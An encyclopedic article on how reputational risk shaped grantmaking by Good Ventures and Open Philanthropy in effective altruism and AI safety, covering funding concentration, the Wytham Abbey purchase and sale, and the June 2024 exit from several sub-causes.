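# Reputational risk as a criterion in effective altruist and AI safety grantmaking

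## Who funds this work, and what reputational risk means to a funder

In grantmaking, reputational risk is the chance that a grant lowers the standing of the funder, or of others linked to it, with people whose opinion affects their work. All kinds of foundations weigh it, but it matters more than usual in effective altruism and AI safety because one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funds most of the philanthropic work there. If they find a grantee too awkward to support, that grantee may not find another funder as large. In June 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, rather than its advisers' staff, decided to stop funding some areas, and people in the field still disagree about how much reputation explains the decision.

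Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how money or a career can do the most good. They support malaria prevention, campaigns on behalf of caged hens, and efforts to prevent global catastrophes. AI safety is research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. The rationality community is the people and organisations around the web forum LessWrong, who study good reasoning and have long worried about AI. The three groups share friends, employers and donors, though many people belong to only one of them.

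### How a grant reaches the money

Good Ventures has employed no full-time staff. It has relied on two outside advisers: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, which began as a project inside GiveWell, became independent in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The organisers of a talk by Tuna, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, put the couple's giving through the foundation at more than $5 billion. They also cover the operating costs of Open Philanthropy, whose staff investigate grants but do not own the money. A grant passes through these steps:

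1. An investigator, often the programme officer for the area, works out a proposal with a potential grantee. There is usually no application form. The process tends to start with an hour's call and to take one to three months.
2. The investigator sends a write-up to senior staff, who decide, usually within two weeks, whether Open Philanthropy will recommend the grant.
3. The recommendation goes to an outside payer, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The payer runs legal checks and decides whether to fund the grant.
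4. The payer transfers the money. For American nonprofits other than universities, the median wait from the start of step three was 25 days in 2023. The investigator then checks in about every six months, and a renewal means a new investigation.

The investigator can drop a grant, senior staff can turn it down, and the payer can refuse it even when everyone at Open Philanthropy wants it. Refusals by the payer were very rare. Of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended by about 2024, over 99.5% went through, and grantees had asked to cancel most of the others. Fewer than about twenty recommended grants had therefore failed for any reason, including any that failed before 2023.

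The number is a poor guide to how much the donors' views mattered, because it leaves out grants that nobody recommended. Donors who help choose grants have little left to refuse at the end, and staff stop writing up grants they know a donor would dislike. Tuna and Moskovitz were founding members of Open Philanthropy's board. Alexander Berger, sole chief executive since 2023, recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that in the very early days the approval process was "an email to Cari". In 2016 Tuna still had to approve every recommendation. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* still puts the figure at over 99.5%, although Good Ventures withdrew from several areas of work in between.

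The couple's day-to-day involvement varied over time. In March 2024 Berger warned that Tuna in particular had recently wanted to be more involved, and that the couple would now have input into some decisions that staff would recently have made alone.

Programme officers at Open Philanthropy had some formal room to disagree with senior staff. Helen Toner, who then managed the grantmaking process, described a "50/40/10 rule" in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an update of March 2017. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to find it easy to imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The officer could give away the last 10% without meeting either condition, though even these grants had to pass basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy. Today the communications team at Coefficient Giving advises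 grantmakers on the risks of potential grants.

### How much of the money comes from one place

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety around 2024. He added that organisations able to take the foundation's money often received 80% of their funding from it. Todd had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

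The best current figure is for Coefficient Giving as a whole, which gave $409 million of the roughly $566 million that Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated on 1 November) lists from the main funders in 2025, or 72%. Some of that money is counted twice because one fund passes it to another. Coefficient also now has donors other than Good Ventures. They accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this outside money more than doubled in 2025 while total giving grew by over 50%, which puts the outside share at around a fifth. If AI safety followed the same pattern, Good Ventures supplied a little under 60% of the listed money.

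Manifund expects Coefficient to give $1 billion in 2026 and all other funders to give about $850 million, though Coefficient's figure also covers pandemics and other catastrophic risks. Coefficient's share is therefore falling, mostly because new funders have arrived. Moskovitz now also gives outside Coefficient, and about $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round was his.

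### Who bears the cost

A grant that attracts hostile attention can harm the funder, its other grantees and the wider movement, though it does not always harm all three.

The funder loses time and peace of mind as well as standing. In the comments under Berger's forum post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz named energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources "more finite than capital", and objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a name for the problem. As an example, he said that in 2019 he and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, yet many people in the city came to revile the couple as Boudin's backers. Stating the facts publicly helped only a little. Moskovitz concluded that donors cannot shed responsibility by giving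 through an intermediary, because the public will trace the money back to them.

The movement is harmed when outsiders take one grantee as typical of everyone in it. Moskovitz wrote in the same thread that some kinds of work hurt "the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". He then withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to, and later explained that he had meant only that his motives were not all personal.

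Other grantees are exposed because they share a donor. Berger reported that when AI policy became a public subject in 2023, journalists grew curious, and sometimes sceptical, about Open Philanthropy's influence on the debate. A think tank that briefs legislators on AI may therefore have to answer for whatever else its donor supports, and it can hardly distance itself if that donor provides 80% of its budget.

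If someone else pays for a project, the original funder and its other grantees avoid most of the reputational risk, but the movement still bears it because reporters will keep describing the project as effective altruist. A commenter made this point to Moskovitz in 2024 and added that other donors might care less about how the movement looks. Moskovitz replied that spreading grants across funders reduces some of the risks, some of the time.

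The risk that funded work itself does harm is separate from reputational risk. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its staff screen for such harm and are wary of work that might speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe.

Take an invented grant of $100,000 to a small lab that studies how to detect lies by AI systems. Suppose the lab's methods would also help companies build more powerful systems sooner. That harm comes from the work, and it happens even if nobody ever learns who paid. Now suppose that the methods are harmless but the lab's director writes essays that most people find repugnant. The damage then depends entirely on people learning of the link. This is association risk, the part of reputational risk that comes from who the grantee is or keeps company with. (If the director were blameless but spent the grant on a retreat at a luxury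 hotel, the risk would still be reputational, but it would come from what the money bought.)

In the example of the repugnant essays, suppose the investigator values the lab's work at $300,000. The funding bar, meaning the lowest expected value per dollar that the funder accepts, is two, so the $100,000 grant needs $200,000 of value to pass. A scandal has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would cost the funder the equivalent of $500,000, its other grantees $400,000 and the movement $600,000, so the expected costs are $50,000, $40,000 and $60,000. A funder that counts only its own expected cost is left with $250,000 of value and makes the grant, while a funder that counts all three is left with $150,000 and declines, even with the same opinion of the lab. In real cases every one of these inputs is a guess, so the decision can depend a good deal on temperament.

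### "Hits-based giving"

Open Philanthropy's early public position was that a funder should tolerate a lot of controversy. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, argued for this in *Hits-based giving* (2016), which compared philanthropy with venture capital. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropists do and make up for many failures. A grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths is worth as much, in expectation, as one certain to prevent 500.

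Karnofsky concluded that Open Philanthropy should not go to great lengths to avoid controversial positions or adversarial situations. All else equal, its staff preferred to avoid them, but they were looking for neglected causes, and a cause is often neglected because it conflicts with social norms or because well-organised groups oppose it. One of his examples was the contraceptive pill. According to the account he relied on, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research, when the subject was too controversial for government and other donors.

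Karnofsky also did not expect to justify every decision fully in writing. He feared that staff would avoid good grants because they were hard to explain to the public. Open Philanthropy therefore separated the case for a grant from its public explanation. Investigators argued for a grant in an internal paper, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other staff rewrote the paper for publication. Karnofsky accepted that the grants would often look to outsiders like poor decisions based on thin evidence and a closed circle of friends. He openly acknowledged that he shared a house with people who had the same interests, and he did not want a rule that barred their advice.

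Staff still had to disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for the best counter-arguments and keep to common-sense ethics. They also had to ask how much damage a project could do if it proved misguided.

The argument works well for grants that simply fail. A venture investor can lose no more than the stake, so nine failures and one great success can make a good portfolio. A scandal is different because it can reduce the value of the funder's other grants. Another difference is that the pill was a disliked idea, while association risk usually concerns a disliked person or group. Backing a neglected idea may bring the enormous success that Karnofsky hoped for. It is less clear what a funder gains from a grantee's association with disliked people, unless that association is the reason nobody else will fund good work. Karnofsky addresses neither point in his list of rules for a hits-based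 funder to reject.

### The collapse of FTX

The field briefly had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist. He paid for the FTX Future Fund, which supported work on pandemics and AI, including at some organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its fraud came to light. Some grantees never received money that the fund had promised, and others faced demands to return money they had received.

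Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Berger wrote that the collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacks better data, the organisation assumes that returns to spending are logarithmic, so halving the money in a field doubles what the next dollar achieves. On that assumption, the best remaining opportunities had become more than twice as valuable, while Open Philanthropy had less to spend. Its available assets fell by roughly half over 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and had recovered about half of the loss by March 2024.

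The collapse also showed how easily a funder can be caught up in someone else's scandal. Open Philanthropy had never taken a donation from FTX or the Future Fund, and shortly before the collapse Karnofsky had published a warning against embracing effective altruism's core ideas without limits. Even so, Moskovitz wrote in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* that outsiders saw him as another "adherent of SBF's worldview". He had taken FTX's arrival as a sign that more donors would follow, and after it vanished he became "fixated", in his word, on the lack of them. Berger's plans for 2024 included thinking about how Open Philanthropy could keep the benefits of its effective altruist grants while having "a little more independence from a community and brand" that it could not control and did not want to.

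## Wytham Abbey: a conference venue that became a symbol

Berger's review of 2023 also named a grant he regretted. In late 2021 Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford dating from 1480, as a venue where people working on catastrophic risks could hold workshops, retreats and conferences. The buyer was the Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed several of the movement's best-known projects. It completed the purchase on 1 April 2022 and sold the house in November 2025 for less than half what it had paid.

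Good Ventures' published grant record, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, lists two grants totaling £17,324,697 (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run the venue. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Oxford researcher who proposed the project, and his wife committed a small part of the cost. If the venue proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, Effective Ventures would sell it and spend the proceeds on its own operations, in place of some of the grants it would otherwise have needed.

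### The case for buying

Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained her reasons in a forum comment after the purchase became controversial. In late 2021 the field seemed to have more money than good projects. Her team was looking for ways to spend more and experimenting with approving proposals by default if they were ready to go, fitted its priorities and did not need enormous sums. It had also surveyed about 200 people working, or interested in working, on the long-run future, and found that in-person events had strongly influenced many of them. Open Philanthropy's grantees already ran dozens of such events a year, mostly around San Francisco and in Britain. With a permanent venue, organisers would not have to find and equip a new place each time, and might hold some events that otherwise would not happen.

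Zabel did not consider the sum enormous, because Effective Ventures could resell the house. She put the real cost in the low millions and thought the charity was unlikely to lose most of the investment. The people behind the project had compared buying with renting venues for events that would happen anyway. They expected buying to result in anything from a moderate saving to a mild loss, depending on how much use the house got.

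Zabel's team discussed appearances, including with Open Philanthropy's communications staff, but mostly considered how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy. She later regretted that they had not thought more about how it would reflect on everyone else. She had seen the house as a resource for people working on existential risk, and had not thought enough about how it would sound once an organisation named the Centre for Effective Altruism was sponsoring it. The grant records also differ on its purpose. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under support for people working on catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures' later version files it under growing "the EA community". Zabel still thought that a funder should have a high bar for rejecting a solid grant over optics, because the habit is hard to limit once started.

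### The reaction

Nobody formally announced the purchase. Cotton-Barratt wanted to avoid hype and planned to publicise the venue when it was ready to take applications for events. Open Philanthropy had a backlog of grants it had not yet published. *The New Yorker* mentioned the "palatial estate" in August 2022, but many effective altruists first heard of it on 4 December, when Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the movement, tweeted about it. FTX had collapsed a few weeks earlier, and Shakeel Hashim, who handled communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, had already explained on the movement's forum that no FTX money went into the house.

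*Reflections on Wytham Abbey* (nikos, 2023) pointed out that effective altruists had said for years that about $5,000 can save a life on average, so people naturally asked why the money had not gone to malaria nets. At that price, $23.2 million would save more than 4,600 people. This figure ignores the resale value of the house, but critics had no better one because Effective Ventures had not published its own calculation. A commenter on another forum post, *Is it time for EVF to sell Wytham Abbey*, recalled asking Cotton-Barratt to publish the cost-benefit analysis and never hearing back.

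Jan Kulveit, a researcher who ran events at Wytham and led an organisation that sponsored a similar purchase near Prague, thought the whole argument was "bikeshedding", a term from a story about a committee that quickly approves a nuclear reactor but argues at length about a bicycle shed, because everyone understands sheds. Billions of dollars were available for work on existential risk and fewer than a thousand people were doing it, so Kulveit thought it sensible to spend a few million to save their time. nikos replied that the way people build a shed is evidence of how they would build a reactor. A commenter called moonjurassic objected, correctly as it turned out, that Effective Ventures might never get its money back because luxurious houses have few buyers.

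Some of the criticism concerned governance rather than luxury. Zabel sat on the board of Effective Ventures while she assessed its application. One commenter, who had worked in nonprofits for 12 years, was astounded that Open Philanthropy allowed this for a grant of more than £10 million. Another replied that Zabel had nothing to gain personally and that Open Philanthropy presumably wanted someone on the board for inside knowledge. That is a fair defence of Zabel, but it doesn't explain why a colleague could not have assessed the application.

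### The sale

Effective Ventures had little time to show that the venue was worthwhile. It got permission to use the house for conferences only in July 2023, according to Savills, the estate agent that later marketed the property. By the end of March 2024, Open Philanthropy had asked Effective Ventures to sell, and the charity had announced that the project would close when its money ran out at the end of April. The charity's board made the formal decision but could hardly have refused. The charity had agreed in advance that Open Philanthropy could make this request, relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding, and had no other donor to pay for running the venue.

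Effective Ventures first asked for roughly what it had paid, then cut the price sharply on the advice of property experts. It completed the sale on 11 November 2025. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) gives the price as £6 million, while Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives it as £5.95 million. The charity had recorded the house in its accounts at about £14.6 million before writing off £8.6 million. Zabel's estimate of the real cost was therefore far too low, even without counting the venue's running costs.

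Berger regretted staying silent about the purchase in 2021, when he was co-chief executive. He had judged that it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution, and so it was not his place to stop it. He wrote that he had missed how something people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" would come to stand for hypocrisy and self-interest, and would damage the reputations of many people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. He did not regret the grant on financial grounds, although the purchase would not have met the higher funding bar that Open Philanthropy set after FTX collapsed. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding has halved, it was not spending aggressively enough before.

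### Did appearances decide the sale?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that the sale made no economic sense. He said Effective Ventures would have to accept a very large discount or leave the house empty for a long time. In his view, it could have kept hosting events while it looked for a buyer, since buyers of such houses expect to wait months. Habryka had also talked to people close to the decision and found them far more interested in public relations than in whether the venue was cost-effective. Open Philanthropy staff had told him that reputation now counted for much more in their grantmaking. He feared that any large enough online mob could now get a good project closed.

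Max Daniel, who had led Open Philanthropy's evaluation of the venue, answered that the recommendation to sell rested mainly on cost-effectiveness. The evaluation found that some past events at Wytham had saved the price of another venue, some would not otherwise have happened, and some had probably gone better because of the setting. Daniel compared these benefits with the operating costs, leaving out the capital tied up in the house. The costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay under its current bar. The venue would have comfortably passed the bar that applied when Open Philanthropy made the grant, before November 2022.

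Daniel then asked whether the venue was likely to improve, which was harder to decide. Reputation mattered here mostly because some organisations might stay away for fear of being linked with the house. Daniel ranked such concerns among the ten most important considerations but not the top three, and behind the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Finally, Daniel asked whether Effective Ventures should keep the building in the hope that someone else would pay to run it. After weighing the likely growth in its value against the returns on other investments, Daniel concluded that keeping it would cost too much.

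Daniel's account is the best evidence available because he did the work himself, though he published no figures and was defending his employer's decision. Cotton-Barratt gives the account some support, even though he was not sure he agreed with the closure and guessed that continued funding might have looked wise by the early 2030s. He understood that a proper cost-benefit analysis lay behind the decision, and he admitted that he had underestimated staff and maintenance costs and had hoped for more really excellent events.

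The charity's accounts make Habryka's economic argument look weaker than it did in 2024. The Wytham project's fund spent about £964,000 in the year to June 2024, and the venue was open for most of that year. The following year, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) moved about £280,000 from its central funds to cover the empty house's running costs. Keeping the events going during the sale would therefore have cost very roughly £700,000 more a year, and Open Philanthropy had just concluded that the events were not worth their running costs. The house was on the market for about 18 months, so its low price is not good evidence of panic. The charity also had a reason to sell that neither Habryka nor Daniel mentioned. In November 2023 its trustees had decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and eventually wind the charity down, so the house would soon have needed a new owner.

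Habryka also doubted that a better result would have saved the venue, and Daniel's answer partly supports him. If the numbers had looked better, Daniel would have spent more time considering the wider damage to reputation, which he guessed would have been a moderately strong reason against funding. He did not know whether Open Philanthropy's leaders, or Tuna and Moskovitz, would have approved a renewal, but he thought they were more likely than usual to refuse. That expectation probably also affected how hard he looked for ways to rescue the project, such as finding another use for the building.

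The higher bar was probably enough on its own to close Wytham. If the venue had narrowly cleared it, concern about reputation could easily have closed the venue anyway. Habryka has since made a broader case against Open Philanthropy's concern with reputation in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode that links to the sale announcement. Its makers call it "pretty one sided" because Open Philanthropy sent a written response but declined to record its own episode.

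### Damage to people who had no say

Most of the people harmed by Berger's mistake had no part in the 2021 decision, and many of them did not know about the house.

It is hard to tell how much reputational harm the purchase did. Daniel found that some organisations might avoid holding events at Wytham because of the association, though some of these cared more about keeping their distance from effective altruism in general. One commenter on the announcement guessed that local organisers had lost energy and morale defending the "castle" while their own budgets shrank, and that some people had drifted away. Nobody seems to have measured these effects. The story also spread within weeks of the FTX collapse, which makes the effects of the two scandals very hard to separate. In February 2026 a Civil Society headline still called the seller a "crypto-backed charity", although the article made clear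 that the money for the house had not come from crypto.

It would be unfair to blame all of this on the public misunderstanding a sensible investment. When a charity buys a very grand house and publishes no analysis to justify it, outsiders have some reason to trust that charity less, as another commenter argued. They have much less reason to distrust a separate organisation that shares its donor or its movement. That organisation doesn't deserve the loss of trust and can do little about it, since it can't publish an analysis of the purchase or sell the house.

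Effective Ventures was also about as central to the movement as an organisation can be. Had Open Philanthropy screened its grantees for disreputable friends or repugnant opinions, the purchase would still have passed, because the problem was what the money bought. Such problems can often be avoided with little sacrifice. According to one later account, the charity chose among three properties with asking prices between £6 million and £15 million, and Wytham was listed at about £15 million. A plainer building might have been less convenient or pleasant, but it could have held many of the same workshops.

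Berger wanted only a higher bar for grants that could look profligate or irresponsible at the expense of the wider communities around Open Philanthropy, and he warned that fear for reputation can leave an organisation unable to make almost any decision. Such a bar does little harm when the problem is a building, because the work can go on somewhere else, but it does much more when people object to the work itself, as they did with some of the areas that Good Ventures left about three months later.

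## Good Ventures leaves a set of areas, June 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures published a three-paragraph statement, *An update from Good Ventures*, announcing that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes". A sub-cause is a strand of work within a larger focus area, such as invertebrate welfare within farm animal welfare. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme and generally planned to keep increasing its grants through Open Philanthropy, but by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term.

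Good Ventures said it was leaving these areas because its leaders had too much to do. It had added many areas over the previous couple of years, as Tuna and Moskovitz worked towards giving fast enough to use up their fortune within their lifetimes. Each new cause and sub-cause took its leaders significant time and energy, which the foundation had not properly planned for, and the work had "stretched us too thin". They now wanted fewer strategies, ones they had time for and felt "more bought in" on. Good Ventures apologised to the grantees and stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and hoped that other donors would take on some of these.

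Good Ventures also wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger, who shared the news on the effective altruism forum, confirmed in the comments that the foundation had not left it to Open Philanthropy to weigh the pros and cons. One pseudonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to leave the areas. The commenter said staff had heard that they were no longer doing the work, not that they needed to find another funder. Berger answered that Open Philanthropy was open to funding the work if a new donor appeared. The commenter named no sources, so Berger's account has better support, though it doesn't show what his colleagues privately thought of the areas.

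In his own post, Berger apologised for the unpleasant surprise to grantees and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He named one affected area, research on whether digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that might have experiences or interests) matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring that field, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. He also described heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. He said more donors would make funding more stable and reduce the time and energy Good Ventures spent dealing with being so much larger than other funders.

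Until those donors arrived, Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. This also affected areas that the foundation was not leaving, because grants there could draw on its attention too. Open Philanthropy also brought forward its plans to advise other philanthropists, and Berger invited anyone looking to give more than $1 million a year in new areas to get in touch.

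### A small share of a large budget

Good Ventures gave very roughly $550 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2024, as estimated from totals that Coefficient Giving later published. Five per cent of that is a little under $30 million a year. A small share of the foundation's budget can still be most of a grantee's funding. For example, if a small research field received $5 million a year, $4 million of it from Good Ventures, the foundation's exit would cut the field's funding by 80% while freeing less than 1% of the foundation's budget.

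A commenter on Berger's post compared this to a mass layoff. One person who loses a job can look for another in a normal market, but when a large plant closes, many people in town are looking at once. Similarly, when the main funder leaves an area, all the organisations in it approach the few remaining donors at the same time. The commenter thought a funder in this position owed grantees patience, particularly when its reasons had little to do with the merits of their work, and asked how long the transition would take. Good Ventures had not given a timetable in its statement.

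The 5% also can't include work that Good Ventures had never started to fund, such as a full programme on digital minds. It may also leave out funding that organisations lost for work outside the closed areas. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed that the policy worked "more like a blacklist". If an organisation did anything in a closed area, Open Philanthropy usually could not fund its other work either, with occasional exceptions where the closed area was a very small part of what it did. Good Ventures did not explain how it had counted such cases.

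### Which areas closed

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas or organisations affected, as Toby Tremlett pointed out in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). People pieced one together from Berger's posts, grantees and each other. The table below lists the areas that became known and their status after October 2025, when Good Ventures reopened some of them.

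| Area | How it became known | Status after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger's post of June 2024 | Open to recommendations |
| Farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects | A grantee and forum commenters | Berger did not mention it |
| Wild animal welfare | A grantee and forum commenters | Berger did not mention it |
| Rationality community building | Moskovitz's comments and a LessWrong commenter | Berger did not mention it |
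| Gene editing, apparently of animals | One forum commenter | Berger did not mention it |
| AI policy work on the political right | Berger's update of October 2025 | A wider range than before, case by case |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Berger's update of October 2025 | Case by case |

The entries on invertebrates and wild animals are solid, because the grantee in the table, Rethink Priorities, is a research group that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on them. The entry on gene editing is less certain, and the commenter who listed it was unsure whether it covered human uses, such as work against malaria. Berger did not say when the limits on right-of-centre AI policy began, so they may not have been part of the June decision.

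According to a reply in the thread, Good Ventures kept its farm animal welfare budget the same after these exits, and money that would have gone to the closed animal strands would go to other work on farm animals. One alarmed commenter had at first mistakenly assumed that Good Ventures was moving money from animals to AI, but some of the closed strands were themselves in AI.

The foundation hoped that other donors would step in, but they couldn't fill gaps they didn't know about, and in June Berger had publicly identified only digital minds. Several people in the thread, including small donors who wanted to help, asked for the full list of areas. One asked whether staff would point out grants they would have recommended if not for the new policy.

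### The comment that Moskovitz took back

Moskovitz's long replies to questions in the thread are the fullest explanation anyone has given. He later deleted his forum account, but other users' replies and quotations still show that the comments were his. Tuna's reasons are documented much less well, which matters because Berger had warned three months earlier that she in particular wanted to be more involved.

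The exchange that shaped most later accounts began when someone asked why research on digital minds should take up more of Good Ventures' attention than technical AI safety grants. The questioner suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone was losing its funding, offered two guesses. The first was that the couple did not think the areas were valuable, and Open Philanthropy lacked the time to persuade them. The second was that the couple had strong opinions about anything that would damage their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them more problems.

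Moskovitz rejected the first guess because he generally believed that all the areas were valuable in expectation. He called the second "basically right" in the comment he later withdrew about the movement's brand. He wrote that digital minds research encourages people to think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He saw that scenario as only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

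Many readers took this as an admission that Good Ventures was dropping good work to protect its image. Moskovitz explained that he had been agreeing with the second half of Habryka's sentence, about the other drawbacks of weird work, and had been pleased to see someone look beyond reputation. He denied that his *Terminator* example was about reputation and complained that people were projecting "PR risk" onto everything he wrote. Later comments convinced him that Habryka had meant only PR, so he concluded he had been wrong to agree. Habryka replied that he had definitely not meant only PR, and by the end both men held that the sentence covered more than reputation.

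### Reputation, attention or conscience

Moskovitz had a point about the *Terminator* example only if reputation is defined narrowly. He worried that the public would misunderstand an argument, not that it would think badly of a donor. But a legislator who believes that AI safety researchers fear conscious robots will probably take them less seriously. This can reasonably be counted as damage to the field's reputation, even if the couple suffer no embarrassment.

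Avoiding bad press does not fully explain which areas Good Ventures dropped. One commenter observed that most or all of the past year's hostile coverage concerned work that the foundation was keeping, chiefly on AI risk. Another, who worried about the loss of funding for shrimp and wild animals, did not think those areas had ever caused a scandal. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but replied that he came from the "less is less" school of PR, so he did want to reduce it where he could. A donor mainly concerned with avoiding hostility would surely have given up national political work first, but he and Tuna continued theirs, although he was anxious about retribution for it and had hoped that it would not be a recurring job.

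Moskovitz also considered the effect on other donors. He had watched the movement become less appealing to them as Good Ventures expanded into more unusual areas, and he believed the two were related. Habryka argued that unusual work had attracted Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb in the first place. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. Neither offered evidence that could settle the question, and both may be right about different donors.

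The official explanation, that the foundation's leaders were short of time, fits some of what Moskovitz wrote. He said he spent some energy on nearly every cause area, and that during the years of expansion the couple's money had felt almost infinite and they had assumed everything else was too. But the closed areas were small, and Open Philanthropy's staff did the investigating. Berger reported that in 2024 Open Philanthropy also launched a $104 million fund against lead poisoning, with Good Ventures among its donors, and began looking for someone to run a new programme on economic growth in poorer countries. Both projects built on earlier work and had money from other donors, so neither clearly broke the June policy, but they suggest that the couple still had time for new projects that few people would object to.

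Moskovitz said the same amount of work was harder for him when he lacked conviction. He gave the example of funding insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about it for a long time and could imagine being persuaded, but wasn't yet. The sums were small but kept growing, as did the number of small areas like it. He had deferred "for a really long time, until it became too much", and would much rather someone who felt strongly about insects took over.

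A commenter offered a third explanation, based on conviction, as a correction to the focus on PR. The commenter described Moskovitz as a virtue ethicist, someone who thinks that acting well and answering for one's actions matter in themselves and not only for their results. In the commenter's view, Open Philanthropy had spent his money on things he did not endorse often enough, and in enough areas, that he no longer wanted to extend blanket trust. Moskovitz replied that endorsement described some of it, but not everything.

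Other comments by Moskovitz support this more strongly. He complained that everyone else had framed the debate as being about reputation, whereas he cared about what he was responsible for. He did not want to wake up again to find that he had paid for the platform of someone he loathed. When Habryka pressed him on the harm the cuts might do, Moskovitz answered that he was only trying to get back "into integrity" with his values.

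Still, he placed digital minds within the circle of moral concern and hoped that someone else would pay for the research, so he did not disapprove of all the work. He could think a grant was a good bet and still not want to answer for it. This may be why he objected so much to the word "PR", since a publicist could spare him some bad headlines but not the feeling that he was responsible.

In one comment he combined these considerations, writing that the areas Good Ventures had left were "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential". He warned again that the pain was not only reputational. This rule fits the choices better than any of the three explanations alone. AI safety and national politics brought plenty of pain, but he believed in them enough to bear it. A quiet programme that he only half believed in could also survive, since he would have little to bear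 except the expense.

The mix of reasons probably varied by area. He mostly described a lack of conviction about insects. For digital minds, he described a confused public message and a full schedule, and for the rationality community, people whose conduct he did not want to answer for. By his own account, reputation played some part in the overall decision, but his comments don't show how large a part.

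### Why he cut whole categories

Habryka asked Moskovitz to judge organisations by their effect on AI risk, a priority the two men shared. He said Moskovitz could leave the judging to Open Philanthropy, or do it himself if he had the time. Moskovitz replied that time was the problem. He said he could not know everyone in the rationality community, and had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust the community by default.

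Good Ventures first tried a narrower approach, which he called a "scalpel", but he could not connect his initial impressions of a grant with the outcomes that later troubled him. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement on this enough either. That left making fewer grants, and he decided that he needed "broad strokes".

Case-by-case screening works when the trouble is visible in the proposal, as it was with Wytham Abbey, which photographs showed to be a grand house. It is much harder to predict whom a grantee will invite to an event two years later, or what a member of an online community will write. In a hypothetical portfolio of 20 grants to such groups, if each has an independent 5% chance per year of producing something the donor finds intolerable, the chance of at least one such episode in a year is about 64%. Rejecting the four most worrying grants lowers that only to about 56%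 if the warning signs are no better than chance, whereas leaving the area lowers it to zero.

Leaving also gives up all 20 projects, including the many that would never have caused trouble. Moskovitz wrote that, after much introspection, he preferred to forgo potential value and no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected benefits that outweigh its harms). Anyone who thinks that people may refuse to be party to certain things can accept this choice without calculating its results. But if a donor should always do whatever has the best expected results, leaving is justified only if the donor's own stress and lost influence are large enough to make it the better choice overall.

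Habryka's main objection was that Good Ventures had misdescribed the policy. The foundation had written about concentrating on fewer priorities, but he saw a ban on "methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the foundation's own aims. For instance, researchers on digital minds were often trying to reduce the risks of AI in the way that seemed best to them. Habryka thought the subject was too complicated for a funder to rule out conclusions beforehand, and proposed holding researchers to standards such as consistency and accurate predictions.

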